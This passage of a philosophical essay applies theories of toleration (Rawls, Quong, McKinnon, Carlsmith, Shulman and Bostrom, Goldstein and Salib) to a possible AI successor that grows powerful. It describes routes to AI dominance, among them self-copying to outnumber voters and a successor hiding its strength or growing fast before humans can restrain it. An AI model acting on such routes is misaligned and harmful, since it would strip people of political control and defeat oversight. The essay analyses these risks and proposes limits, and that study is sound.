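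The fast-growing case may have a partial solution that Rawls does not discuss. If a group gains power faster than its members can change, the restriction that best fits his purposes would slow its growth and leave belief and speech alone. This would be outrageous for a religious sect, because the state would have to limit conversions or births, but for a successor it could mean withholding resources such as power stations, as the German funding rule suggested. The delay would give Rawls's process time to work if the successor responds to fair treatment, but it would only postpone the problem with a paperclip maximizer.

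### Whether Rawls underrates militant groups

Some critics doubt that the process works reliably even on humans. Vicente Medina, in *Militant Intolerant People*, calls it "an empirically dubious assumption" that intolerant groups will fade if they cannot take over at once. He thinks that a group that fails to persuade people is more likely to stay on the fringe, where alienation can make its members more radical. He points to Germany's Weimar Republic and the Second Spanish Republic, where extremist parties used their political freedoms to help bring down democracy. Rawls attributed Weimar's collapse to traditional elites who failed to support it, but Medina thinks Rawls neglects the part the extremists played.

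A defender of Rawls can reply that section 35 is about a well-ordered society, whose members already accept its principles, and that Weimar was not one. Medina himself mentions the related objection that neither Germany nor Spain had a long record of stable constitutional democracy, whereas the United States survived a civil war without permanently giving up its freedoms. This reply preserves Rawls's argument but limits his confidence to societies with deep support for just institutions, and few would describe humanity as a whole that way.

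Section 35 also allows opponents of a violent party to restrict it without waiting for disaster, if the party is gaining ground and the danger to free institutions is plain. Medina's criticism is stronger against a rule in Rawls's later book, *Political Liberalism* (2005, first published in 1993). There Rawls defends a very broad right to political speech, including advocacy of revolution. In a passage that Medina quotes, Rawls says that a government may suspend this freedom only in a constitutional crisis, when free institutions "cannot effectively operate or take the required measures to preserve themselves". Medina considers it possibly suicidal to let extremists bring about such a crisis before doing anything to stop them.

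Rawls set the bar so high because people who call for revolution usually give reasons, some of which may be good, and a government that silences them also prevents everyone else from judging whether the society is just. Medina accepts that officials often overreact and that emergency restrictions often turn out to have been unnecessary. Still, if a rule permits restricting a successor only once free institutions can no longer protect themselves, the restrictions would probably come too late.

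Medina also reports that militants regard liberal toleration as a sham, because they expect to lose it as soon as they become strong enough to matter. He answers that they are asking for protection so that they can deny it to everyone else. This is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but a group that expects to lose its freedom when it becomes strong still has a reason to hide its strength or to grow as fast as it can. Even a tolerant successor has this reason if it doubts that humans could tell it apart from an intolerant one.

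### Containing unreasonable doctrines

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls calls people *reasonable* if they are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them as long as others do. He seems to think that some doctrines will always reject democratic freedoms. Society must contain them "like war and disease" so that they do not overturn political justice, he writes in a passage quoted in Pennanen's *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior*. This is more pessimistic than section 35, although a doctrine can survive for centuries while many of the people born into it gradually leave it.

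Pennanen points out that Rawls never specifies what containment involves. Some of Rawls's followers think it is enough not to argue with people who reject liberal democracy. Others would allow the state to suppress illiberal ideas when they pose a clear and imminent danger, the view most often attributed to Rawls. A third group would let the state act before the danger is imminent.

In *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011), the political philosopher Jonathan Quong defends early action against unreasonable citizens. He counts citizens as unreasonable if they deny that society should be a fair system of cooperation, that citizens are free and equal, or that reasonable people will disagree about how to live. Citizens who accept these ideas but do not give them priority are also unreasonable. Quong argues that unreasonable citizens keep the ordinary rights and benefits of citizenship, but that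 the state may try to stop their ideas from spreading because a liberal society needs most of its members to support its principles.

How far the state may go depends on the threat. Quong would mostly leave alone a reclusive community like the Amish, who take little part in wider politics, and would expect to contain politically active groups more often. But he thinks a school that leaves children unable to understand and act on principles of justice may justify intervention even when the threat to society is low.

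Quong also argues that there is no right to be unreasonable. He thinks rights exist to serve the ideal of fair cooperation between free and equal people, so they cannot protect activities whose main aim is to attack that ideal. In the 3:16am interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he applies this to neo-Nazis who want to march through the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing. He says they have no more right to do this than to steal people's property on the grounds that the owners' interests don't matter. He treats parents who choose a strict religious school differently, because some of their reasons are reasonable and the state has to weigh those against the case for containment.

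Several critics think this gives the state too much power. According to Pennanen, Michele Bocchiola objects that it may be almost impossible to tell whether a supposed threat is real. Pennanen also draws on Cass Sunstein's argument that people with fairly moderate views become more extreme when they discuss them only with one another, so driving a doctrine out of public debate could make it more dangerous. Quong can answer that, on his view, the state needs extremely compelling reasons to restrict a basic right. That makes abuse less likely, but the state would still have to judge how dangerous a doctrine is before most of its effects have occurred.

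Hillel Steiner, in *Unreasonableness and Rights*, objects to the explanation. He argues that the state may prohibit unreasonable conduct because it violates other people's just rights, not because it is unreasonable. On this view, deciding what to prohibit requires first working out who is entitled to what.

Quong's approach suits a fast-growing successor better than Rawls's does, because it lets humans act before the danger is imminent. If the successor planned to enslave people, Quong and Steiner would agree that it had no right to do so. They would disagree about a successor that rejected the ideal of fair cooperation but took only matter that nobody owned. Quong could call its aims unreasonable and consider containing it. Steiner would first ask whether anyone else was entitled to a share of the matter, and that question seems hard to avoid.

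### People who would suppress others if they could

Catriona McKinnon (2013), in *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal*, comes closer to Rawls's original view of the sect. She imagines Liberalia, a just society where some men wear bowler hats for religious reasons. The *milliners* want the law to make every man wear one in public, and the *secularists* want to ban them. Members of either group who attack people in the street are criminals, and the state punishes them. The interesting cases are the "passive" milliners and secularists, who obey the law and campaign to change it but would oppress the others if they had enough political power.

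These people accept Liberalia's constitution only as a truce while they are too weak to replace it. In *Tolerating the Conditionally Tolerant* (2020), William Edmundson asks how a liberal culture can tolerate groups that are only conditionally tolerant and stay true to its principles. McKinnon answers that the state should oppose what these groups stand for but leave them free to pursue it lawfully.

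She concedes that they do harm. Each new recruit means one fewer citizen who supports the constitution out of conviction, and if too many join, the state will have to rely on force to maintain it. The campaigns also damage the self-respect of the men they target, who learn that many of their fellow citizens do not regard them as equals. The state may respond by teaching children that they are free to leave their religion, or by outlawing discrimination at work, but it must not stop the campaigners from speaking or recruiting, even though they would willingly stop others from doing so.

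McKinnon argues mainly against Peter Jones, who holds that an ideal liberal state is neutral and so has no use for toleration. She replies that neutrality covers only reasonable views, and that the state has good reason to oppose the milliners. She still thinks people like the milliners belong in an ideal society, even though they are not fully reasonable, because they obey the law. An ideal that left them out would be "a pretty fantasy" with no advice for actual societies. It would also give up on Rawls's hope that people who first obey for convenience may come to believe in what they are obeying.

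A law-abiding successor that would suppress others if it could is much like the passive milliners. McKinnon's argument seems to me a good reason to let it speak, organize and look for supporters while humans argue against it openly. But she can safely be this tolerant because the milliners' lobbying never succeeds in Liberalia. The constitution protects the men they dislike, whatever they persuade people to believe. With a successor, that protection would last only as long as someone else could enforce it.

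## Societies that harm their own members or remake others

McKinnon's milliners live under the same constitution as the men they want to coerce. Other intolerant groups have their own territory and government, and outsiders have to decide whether to interfere. Rawls's earlier discussion of the intolerant sect concerned citizens of one country. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he asks how liberal countries should treat foreign ones that deny their members equal liberty.

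Rawls thinks liberal peoples owe tolerance to some societies that are not liberal. A liberal people that tolerates another society, in his sense, does not use military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make it change. It also recognizes that society as an equal member of the "Society of Peoples", his name for the societies that follow a shared and reasonably just international law. The tolerated society therefore has a share in making their common arrangements.

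### Kazanistan

Rawls's example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Islamic country that does not separate church and state. Only Muslims can hold its highest political and judicial offices, but people of other faiths practise their religions without fear and can rise to senior commands in the army. The rulers have not sought an empire, partly because their theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual struggle, not a military one.

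Rawls calls a society like this *decent* if it meets several conditions:

- It has no aggressive aims, and it seeks influence abroad only in ways that respect other societies' independence.
- Its law secures basic human rights for everyone. These include subsistence and security, freedom from slavery and forced occupation, personal property, the like treatment of like cases, and enough liberty of conscience that nobody is persecuted.
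- Its law imposes moral duties that members can recognize as duties, and does not rest on force alone.
- Its judges and officials sincerely, and not unreasonably, believe that the law serves the common good of all members, and they are willing to defend it in public.

Kazanistan, a society Rawls imagines, has no principle of one person, one vote. Everyone belongs to a group, and the rulers must consult a body representing each group before they decide. People may dissent, and officials must answer the substance of the complaint. Rawls imagines that dissent has already brought important reforms in women's rights. A decent society must also let people emigrate and help them do so.

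Rawls doesn't claim that Kazanistan is fully just, but he rejects the argument that nonliberal societies deserve sanctions because they fail to treat people as free and equal. He says this argument assumes, without showing, that such a failure justifies sanctions. It can be right to treat universities as equals even though some choose their presidents by a vote of all members and others by consulting recognized groups, and he thinks the same can hold for peoples.

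Rawls's main positive reason for tolerating decent nonliberal societies is mutual respect. People are attached to their own culture and take part in its public life, so if liberals treated a decent society as inferior, its members would probably become bitter and less willing to reform. Liberals who believe their institutions are better should expect the members of a society they treat with respect to see the advantages for themselves. Rawls even opposes liberal governments paying decent ones to become more liberal, though he allows private citizens to raise money for this.

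### Outlaw states

Rawls calls a state an *outlaw* if it will go to war whenever war serves its interests, or if it violates human rights at home. In his view, liberal and decent peoples need not tolerate either kind. He says that aggressive states make everyone less safe. That is a good reason not to tolerate them, but it does not apply to a state that oppresses only its own people.

In a footnote, Rawls imagines a developed society resembling the Aztecs that is harmless to its law-abiding neighbours but keeps its lower class as slaves and holds the younger ones for human sacrifice. He thinks other peoples should first try to persuade this society that it cannot cooperate with them while it does this. If the offences are egregious and sanctions have no effect, he accepts intervention by force. On his account, human rights bind every society, whether or not anyone inside it supports them.

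### The people inside

The main liberal objection is that Rawls tolerates groups at the expense of the individuals in them. Suppose a Christian woman in Kazanistan wants to sit on its highest court. Her government will not let her, and the equal standing that Rawls gives her country does not help her. Catherine Audard argues that his criteria are too relaxed and justify too many limits on human rights, and she calls *The Law of Peoples* "almost anti-individualistic".

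Some liberals would avoid the problem by putting individuals from the whole world into a single original position. Not knowing which country they belonged to, they would presumably insist on equal basic liberties everywhere. Rawls replies that this would commit liberal governments to reshaping every other society until all were liberal, and so would assume from the start that only liberal societies are acceptable. He also insists on distinguishing how peoples treat each other from how they treat their own members. He admits that decent societies are unjust by liberal standards, but thinks mutual respect among peoples, and the reforms it may encourage, matter more.

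This is a better argument against sanctions than for full standing. The respect goes to the people as a whole, and foreign criticism of the rule about judges might offend their rulers but be welcome to the woman the rule excludes. Rawls does leave liberal citizens free to criticize. His better answer is that he has not abandoned her, since she keeps her basic rights, is entitled to a reply when she protests, and can leave.

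However, people can leave only if they have somewhere to go. Rawls says many rights depend on others in this way, such as the right to marry, which requires a willing partner. But a small child can't emigrate, and if a successor ever governed everything within reach, nobody else could either. Some of his critics also argue that only liberal democracies reliably protect even the basic rights on his list. He concedes they may be right, but says he is asking only whether people can imagine a decent hierarchical society and whether they should tolerate it if it existed.

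Rawls nevertheless writes that something like Kazanistan is "the best we can realistically—and coherently—hope for". In *From Utopia to Kazanistan* (2002), Tasioulas considers this a counsel of despair and criticizes Rawls's "human rights minimalism". According to Audard, relativists such as John Gray make the opposite complaint, that Rawls extends a liberal idea of justice to cultures that may not accept it. A short list of rights is likely to attract both complaints, because it protects people from the worst treatment but not from many milder injustices.

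### The Baby-Eaters

Yudkowsky's 2009 novella *Three Worlds Collide* is about much worse treatment. He wrote it partly to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. A human research ship investigates a wormhole route that has flared up unexpectedly. At the far end, the crew find the remains of an exploded star and meet ships from two alien species.

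The first species are crystalline creatures that the humans name the Baby-Eaters. In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat all but about one. "Baby" is a poor translation, because the children can talk, and they run away and protest as the adults catch them. The ship's engineer later works out that a child's brain survives for about a month inside the parent, probably in great pain.

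The Baby-Eaters' custom of eating their children began among early farmers who had more offspring than food. Tribes that ate some of their young did better, and they punished any parent who hid a child. The Baby-Eaters' word for "good" means "to eat children", and they have come to see the sacrifice as the central truth of life. For that reason they refuse to alter themselves to have one child each, although they now could.

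They are intolerant of dissent among themselves but fairly polite to outsiders. They execute individual heretics, and in their last war, centuries ago, the believers in science killed everyone who rejected it. They have been at peace since. When they learn that humans do not eat their own children, they send a long, carefully composed message urging humans to start, rather than attacking. In it they argue that heavier selection would speed up human evolution, and they quote human writers on the virtue of sacrifice.

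The crew cannot agree on a response. One officer begins to say that nobody can impose human standards on aliens, and another slaps him. The pilot wants to destroy the alien ship while it is undefended and come back with an army to rescue the children. The commander, Akon, refuses to fire on a ship that has not fired on them. The Confessor, an officer whose job is to keep the others sane, stops the pilot because the pilot has not said what he would do after winning.

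### Interfering for the children's sake

The Baby-Eaters are an easy case for interference in principle under the harm condition. Someone who stops an adult from eating a child need not show that Baby-Eater values are worse than human ones, because the child is a separate being with wishes of its own, and it is running away. Carlsmith points out that liberals already override boundaries to protect victims inside them. Parents may not torture their children in their own living room, and states may not commit genocide within their own borders. He contrasts the Baby-Eaters with aliens who make paperclips and hurt nobody.

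A surviving Baby-Eater's approval of the custom cannot replace the consent of the children it killed. He could say that he once ran from his own parents and is now glad that they kept the custom, but he is the one in a hundred who survived. The other ninety-nine died before they were old enough to approve.

A commenter on *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, a blog post by the novelist Peter Watts, argues that people can call the Baby-Eaters simply wrong only if they treat human standards of suffering as the norm. This objection would be serious if humans were judging the life of a contented alien. But here they can apply the children's own standard, which is clear from how the children behave.

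The Baby-Eaters are therefore much like Rawls's Aztecs, an outlaw society that harms its own members but not outsiders. Rawls's first steps might have little effect on them. He hopes a society will give up its sacrifices in order to trade and cooperate with others, but the Baby-Eaters already cooperate well with one another and regard eating their babies as the purpose of that cooperation.

Deciding what a rescue should consist of is harder. The case for interfering justifies only protecting the children, not exterminating the adults or suppressing their literature. But the rescued children would grow up wanting to eat their own children, so the humans would have to return every generation, keep the whole species under guard, or change its nature. The pilot suggests altering the Baby-Eaters to have one child at a time, and the ship's psychologist replies that they would hate themselves for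 being unable to do what they think is good.

That would be a serious harm, though hardly as serious as the deaths. According to the pilot, the Baby-Eaters kill ten times as many children every year as there are adults in the species. The Confessor's demand still seems right, because a war that killed great numbers and left the custom in place would help nobody. Under the harm condition, outsiders may act for the children, but they also need a plan that would make the children better off.

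### The Super-Happies

The humans call the second species "Super-Happies" because its own name doesn't translate. They exchange thoughts during sex and feel one another's emotions directly. They have abolished pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves, and they have no crime or war. When they learn about the Baby-Eaters, most of their crew are too distressed to carry on. Their technology is far ahead of everyone else's.

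They find human suffering intolerable as well, and they propose to change all three species:

- The Baby-Eaters would eat their young only before the young become conscious.
- Humans would no longer feel pain, embarrassment or romantic distress.
- The Super-Happies would learn to make art and jokes, which humans value.
- Humans and Super-Happies would both acquire a desire to eat unconscious infants, as a concession to the Baby-Eaters.

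The Baby-Eaters refuse, as the Super-Happies had predicted. The Super-Happies destroy the Baby-Eaters' ship and plan to return to change the rest of the species anyway. Akon, who has no means of resisting, accepts the terms on behalf of humanity.

Yudkowsky wrote two endings, which diverge when the Confessor draws a stun weapon. In one, he stuns the pilot, the agreement stands, and humanity is to undergo the changes. In the other, he stuns Akon, who is sane but would have kept his word. The crew fly back to Huygens, the colony they set out from, and blow up its star, which cuts the route between the Super-Happies and the rest of humanity. They give less than four hours' warning, and about fifteen billion people die. In *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter before the endings, Yudkowsky announced that the second would count as the true ending only if a reader thought of it first, and several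 readers suggested destroying Huygens.

The Super-Happies can still reach the Baby-Eaters after the explosion, so the alien children will presumably be saved in either ending. The second ending protects the remaining humans' freedom to stay as they are, but it sacrifices people who had no more say than they would have had under the Super-Happies. When the president of the Huygens Central Clearinghouse demands nine hours to finish evacuating the planet, her own Confessor stuns her.

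Whether the crew were right depends largely on how bad it would be to be changed.

### Whether forced improvement is a harm

The Super-Happies would say that they are harming nobody, because everyone will be happier afterwards. They are correct if harming people means making them worse off and if happiness alone determines how well off people are.

But the harm condition also covers violations of rights. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her will wrongs her even if the operation adds ten years to her life. Altering someone's mind by force is at least as serious a violation. Mill would not have accepted the benefit to her as a justification either, because he allowed force against competent adults only to prevent harm to others.

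People's approval of a change to their minds counts for little when the change itself produced that approval. Otherwise, any species able to rewrite minds could justify whatever it liked. The Super-Happies might reply that people will approve once they have changed. But if the Baby-Eaters had the better technology, they could alter humans to love eating conscious children, and those humans would approve as well.

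Someone whom the Super-Happies alter has no part in deciding what she becomes. People also change a great deal in ordinary life without agreeing to it. A woman of twenty-five, for example, has few of the desires she had at five. But most of that change is gradual, and she can resist some of it, argue about it and choose between influences.

The Super-Happies have a much stronger argument about children. An adult may choose to keep feeling pain, but when she has a child she also chooses pain for someone who has not agreed to it. One reader of *The Super Happy People*, an earlier chapter, asks why the children should keep suffering if nobody can give a good reason for it. Humans used the same form of argument against the Baby-Eaters. Human parents could also say they are glad of their own childhoods, and the Super-Happies could answer that their upbringing taught them to be glad.

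The cases differ, since nearly all human children survive to judge their upbringing for themselves, and a grazed knee is far less severe than a month of dying. But the argument shouldn't be dismissed, because a court today might well overrule parents who refused their child an anaesthetic before surgery. If preventing severe pain became safe and cheap, refusing it could come to look much like refusing the anaesthetic.

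Even so, the argument does not support everything the Super-Happies want. A commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* suggests switching pain off by default and letting people turn it on once they are old enough to choose. That would protect children and leave adults free. Saving human children from pain also would not require making anyone want to eat infants.

How much freedom the harm condition leaves people depends largely on how bad suffering must be before outsiders may act. Rawls's list includes rights against slavery, massacre and persecution, and societies with many different ways of life can respect those rights. The Super-Happies set no such threshold. If any suffering justifies interference, outsiders may correct every upbringing and every love affair, and people have little left to decide for themselves.

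### Compromise with someone who can insist

Unlike most conquerors, the Super-Happies do offer to change themselves too. They also try to give some weight to everyone's values, including those that disgust them.

The number of changes on each side is a poor measure of what each gives up. In the comments on *Three Worlds Decide*, one reader calls the deal "preposterously one-sided" because Super-Happy art and jokes are worth almost nothing to the other species, while humans care a great deal about keeping their identity. The Super-Happies would add some new pleasures to a life they already like. The humans would lose experiences that many of them consider part of being human, and the Baby-Eaters would lose what they consider the point of being alive.

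The threat behind the offer makes its fairness harder to judge. When people are free to refuse a bargain, their agreement is some evidence that the terms suit them. Akon's agreement is not, because he expects the Super-Happies to carry out the changes whatever he says. The Baby-Eaters refused, and it made no difference. Rawls asks peoples to propose principles that others could reasonably accept as equals, but the Super-Happies expected one of their offers to be refused.

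Terms can be fair even when one party is much stronger. If the Super-Happies had insisted only that nobody torture or kill children, and had left consenting adults alone, humans might have accepted this even if they had been strong enough to refuse. The stronger party can therefore use a simple but useful test, which is whether it would offer the same terms to an equal. Terms that protect victims have a good chance of passing, but terms that require every adult to become a different sort of person probably do not.

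Rawls's conditions give a similar result. A decent society seeks influence only in ways that respect the independence of others. The Super-Happies fail this condition, although they are kinder than the rulers of Kazanistan and treat one another far more equally. Rawls could accept their intervention against the Baby-Eaters if sanctions had failed, but he could hardly accept intervention against humans merely because humans feel pain and embarrassment.

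A successor could behave like the Super-Happies without hostility or greed. It might cure diseases and prevent wars, then begin to correct the people it had saved and sincerely adopt some of their tastes in return. Another reader of *Three Worlds Decide* wonders what would happen if the Super-Happies kept meeting new species and compromising with each one. Eventually there would be a single blended civilization, with nobody left outside it who still wanted what it had excluded.

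## A law-abiding group that comes to dominate

The Super-Happies change other species by force. A group could also take over most of the future without forcing anyone, by earning more money, having more children and winning more votes than everybody else. Carlsmith explores this in a thought experiment about people who like paperclips. He tells it in stages, which makes it easier to see where a liberal should start to worry and what she could then do.

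### Neighbours who like paperclips

The story starts in a liberal society much like present ones, but with one extra sect, the *humans-who-like-paperclips*, which arose in the 1960s and has been growing ever since. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding. They mainly want to use their own money to make paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their back gardens, and the richer members own entire warehouses.

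Carlsmith doubts that basic liberal norms give anyone grounds to object to the paperclip sect. The sect does not seem importantly different from Alicia, a neighbor who listens to noise music in her free time, or Maria, who collects stamps. It meets the harm condition because it injures nobody, and the reciprocity condition because it leaves Alicia and Maria to their own hobbies.

A neighbour might still think the warehouses are a sad waste of steel. Carlsmith calls wishes about what other people do with what is properly theirs *meddling preferences*. A liberal can have such preferences as long as she doesn't enforce them. He points out that many theories of what makes the world good are meddling, because they apply to the whole world, including other people's garages. A utilitarian who wants as much pleasure as possible would object to Jim watching bad television drunk when he would get more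 pleasure from Mozart.

Carlsmith takes the same view of aliens. Suppose a human woke up in a peaceful alien civilization that used all its resources to make paperclips and had no suffering but very little happiness. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that the human should mostly leave the aliens alone, even if he could take over their government and would much rather their factories made something more fun.

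### Growing rich by fair means

Carlsmith then imagines that the sect succeeds. Its members are smarter, more productive and better coordinated than almost everyone else. Their bargains are all voluntary, fully informed and good for both sides, and they make other people richer and healthier. They multiply unusually fast, own a growing share of capital, and gain political influence by more open methods than many of their rivals. Analysts expect that within a few decades they will have more power than all other groups combined, just when new technology will give the leading group enormous influence over the future.

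An obvious fear is that the group will stop being nice once nobody can force it to be. Carlsmith sets this fear aside by asking readers to suppose they somehow know it won't happen. In his scenario, nobody hides slaves in the paperclip piles, and everyone else keeps secure property, very ample by today's standards, to use as they prefer, but most of the future's resources still become paperclips.

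He thinks that turning nearly everything within reach into paperclips would be "a catastrophic waste of potential", and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of roughly twenty billion reachable galaxies. A series of individually innocent steps could therefore end in what he considers a disaster. He leaves open why the existing political order would let it happen.

### Killing people and outcompeting them

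The paperclip maximizer produces much the same outcome as the sect, but by murder and theft. Anyone who judged futures only by what fills the galaxies would find the two outcomes almost equally bad, because the property the sect leaves to other people is tiny compared with the rest.

Carlsmith thinks that violating people's boundaries is very different from beating them in a competition, and a case about self-defence shows why the difference matters. A woman may kill five people who break into her house to kill her, if she has to. But if she is dying and can reach the hospital only by driving over five people on the road, she may not do it, even though the number of deaths is the same.

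Humans facing the maximizer are like the woman in her house, but humans facing the sect are more like a country racing another to settle empty land. The country that loses such a race cannot claim that it was invaded. Carlsmith still does not think the stakes are small, because people have fought most of their wars over land, and whole lineages have died out for lack of it.

Someone who dreads the paperclip future may therefore compete with the sect by starting businesses, raising children who love music, and trying to talk its members out of their hobby. If she burned down their warehouses, she would be the aggressor. Carlsmith also warns that the more value differences people accept as grounds for violence, the more they are asking for either violence or a world in which everyone has the same values.

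She may therefore see a catastrophe coming and still have to forgo her most effective means of stopping it. Carlsmith does not promise that she will win. He writes that minimal versions of liberalism are compatible with a future in which love, joy and even consciousness have vanished, so people who care about these things also need enough power to preserve them.

Carlsmith also denies that liberalism is a fully "neutral arbiter". Liberals take a side when they protect the paperclip collector and stop the sadist who wants to use his garden as a torture chamber, and Carlsmith expects that drawing such lines will require some specifically human values. This admission is limited, because liberals can openly value freedom and bodily safety and still refuse to rank paperclips against stamps. But they cannot tell the sect that their rules would appeal to every rational being.

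### Doubts about the story

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Q Home asks how consensual the sect's bargains really were if everybody could predict the outcome and most people did not want it. Q Home concludes that this "looks like coercion."

Each customer gains from her own purchase and changes the future too little to notice, so she has no reason to refuse, but together the customers give the sect control of the galaxies. This is a problem, though coercion seems the wrong word for it, since nobody threatened anyone. Pollution works in a similar way, and governments tax polluters without accusing them of violence. A government that wanted to tax the sect's growth would need a reason that did not assume paperclips are worthless. It could argue that no group should gain permanent power over everyone else, and apply the same limit to stamp collectors and musicians.

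Q Home is also suspicious of the sect's values because they require unlimited resources, and would be willing to keep such values in check for that reason. But the commenter also gives a more sympathetic example: people who want to calculate Busy Beaver numbers, a fast-growing sequence in mathematics, and would always have a use for another computer. Many people would respect that hobby, so it is hard to treat wanting unlimited resources as a sign of bad character. It does give others a practical reason to set limits early.

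Two other commenters think the paperclip example makes the outcome look worse than it would be. Slimepriestess expects that most alien values would produce things humans could partly appreciate, just as someone who would never collect stamps may find a stamp collection beautiful. Each paperclip might stand for a moment in its maker's life. The other commenter, oligo, imagines that human enthusiasts would argue about brands, split into rival schools, admire heroes of the movement, and still care about friends, sex and physical comfort. Their descendants would probably lose interest.

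The children of a human sect's enthusiasts grow up among other people and read other people's books, so a sect that is a majority in one century may be a small group in the next. This is a good reason to worry less about a human sect than about a mind that could copy itself exactly, which would not have to lose members this way.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI and philosophy, argues against letting AIs with different values control resources. Otherwise, he says, humans or their descendants might one day work out what is worth doing but by then control only a small part of the universe. If they keep the resources, they can always hand over power later if they decide it is right.

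Carlsmith replies that Yudkowsky's programmers could use the same argument to empower only themselves at first and promise to share later. Dai answers that other people would not trust the programmers and would fight them, and that small groups have a poor record of solving moral questions on their own. He also distinguishes between taking power away from people and giving AIs power they do not yet have.

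That last distinction limits how far Dai's argument applies to the paperclip sect. Caution may be a good reason not to give a group power, but the sect has already earned its power, and confiscating it would provoke the conflict Dai wants to avoid. His advice is useful mainly at the start, when people are still deciding who may own property or vote.

The story also depends on knowing that the sect will stay nice, and Seth Herd, another commenter, asks how anyone could know this. No Set Gauge, a blog that builds on Carlsmith's essays, adds that free competition may not last even if everyone respects the rules at first. Some ways of behaving gain power more effectively than others, so they end up with a disproportionate share of the future. If the winners become strong enough to ignore other people's boundaries, the free competition that let them win will end.

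### Winning elections by copying

A human who wants allies has to be charming, keep promises or share the gains. An AI could do these things too, but the AI researcher Steven Byrnes points out in his comment on the essay that it could instead make more copies of itself. He suspects this would remove much of the strategic advantage of getting along with others.

A law-abiding group could come to dominate elections quickly. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and gives the vote to one AI. The AI copies itself once a month, every copy does the same, and each copy gets a vote. After *n* months there are 2ⁿ AIs, or about 67 million after 26 months and 134 million after 27. From then on, the AIs outnumber the human voters and can win any election in which they vote together.

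The whole process takes two years and three months. A year before the end, the copies cast only about 33,000 votes, or 0.03 percent of the total, so a court that measured their strength by election results would find them even weaker than the NPD. Even if every human now alive could vote, the copies would need only about six more months.

These numbers depend on somebody paying for enough computers and on the copies continuing to agree with one another, but not on anyone breaking a law. Rawls worried that members of a fast-growing sect might not have time to become attached to free institutions. With the copies, there may not even be time to notice the growth.

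It may also be unclear how many voters there are. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a "fission-fusion monster", a humanlike mind that can divide and merge at will. It could split into a million people for election day and then merge back into one. Tailcalled, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, sees the same problem with boundaries in general. If everyone must respect the boundaries of some minimal kind of entity, anybody can gain influence by producing many such entities.

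In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds could reproduce fast enough to match centuries of human population growth in a fraction of a lifetime. They conclude that ordinary democratic principles would entitle an enormous digital majority to political control, including over welfare payments and the system of property rights.

In the happier parts of Carlsmith's story, everyone outside the sect keeps an ample, secure property, but legislators decide what counts as property and how much tax its owners pay. A majority could legally shrink the others' gardens a little each year. The others would depend on the majority's goodwill, as people do under Forst's permission conception.

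### Minds that benefit more

Digital minds might have strong claims to resources even if they never voted. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined "utility monsters" that gain far more from any sacrifice than the people making it lose. He objected that utilitarianism would apparently require sacrificing everyone to them.

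Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways in which digital minds could come to resemble Nozick's monsters:

- They could cost much less to keep alive. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful argument for giving it to them when energy was scarce.
- They could run faster. A mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human has a thousand years of experience in one calendar year.
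- Their designers could free them from boredom and from most pain, which evolution gave humans for its own reasons and not for their benefit.
- They could have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom's chapter fails to distinguish between two ways digital minds could have greater claims than humans. A single mind might benefit more than any human could from the same resources, or there might be so many minds that their claims add up to more. Shulman and Bostrom list fast reproduction among the ways to make super-beneficiaries, although it doesn't make any individual better at benefiting. The objection is fair, and the distinction matters to a liberal because a limit on copying would deal with claims that come from numbers,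 but not with one mind that gained a million times as much as a human from the same resources.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that this is a problem for non-utilitarians too, because familiar welfare policies are enough to cause trouble. Suppose a government divides a trillion dollars a year equally among its citizens. With 100 million humans, each gets $10,000. After the 27 doublings described above, there are about 234 million claimants, and each gets a little under $4,300. If the doubling could go on for another year, each would get less than two dollars, though a digital mind might still be able to live on that.

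To avoid this, the government would have to limit reproduction or treat humans better than digital minds with equal or greater need. Shulman and Bostrom take both options seriously but ask whether favouring humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

They think a compromise could satisfy nearly everyone. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99 percent of all resources and humans got 0.01 percent, a utilitarian would have 99.99 percent of what she wanted. Humans might have over 90 percent of what they wanted, because advanced technology would make even a tiny share enormous. On Ord's figure, 0.01 percent would be two million galaxies. The hard part is making sure the larger party keeps the agreement.

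### Rules against manufactured majorities

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib are more confident in familiar institutions, arguing that markets and democratic government are the best way to manage even a far future with advanced AI and space colonies. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, such as falling wages and concentrated wealth, but wrongly concluded that only a radical break could prevent a crisis. Liberal societies responded with welfare states and redistribution that nobody could have predicted in detail.

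Goldstein and Salib ask which institutions will produce the most value on average, not which could produce the best possible future. In one of their examples, a small group of well-meaning people has only a 20 percent chance of seizing power and bringing about a future worth half of the physical maximum, so the expected value is 10 percent of the maximum. A liberal society certain to reach 45 percent would be a much better choice, even though the group would achieve more if it succeeded.

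They think markets can absorb AIs fairly easily, given suitable new laws. Absorbing them into a democracy is harder, because people can produce AIs cheaply and tune their political preferences. If every AI had one vote, AIs could quickly outnumber human voters, and whoever bought the most computing power could in effect buy the election.

The ability to manufacture voters would break two mechanisms on which one defence of democracy depends. First, a leader who needs the support of half the population cannot afford to bribe each of them, so she builds roads and schools that benefit everyone. If one company could manufacture half the voters, she would need to please only that company. Second, democracy lets the rich make a believable promise to share their wealth, because the poor will still have their votes after the threat of revolution has passed. The poor would have little reason to believe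 that promise if the rich could manufacture a majority to repeal it.

Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies:

- The law could deny the vote to AIs that somebody designed to do a particular human's bidding, because each would only repeat its principal's vote.
- It could cap the share of all votes that AIs cast together.
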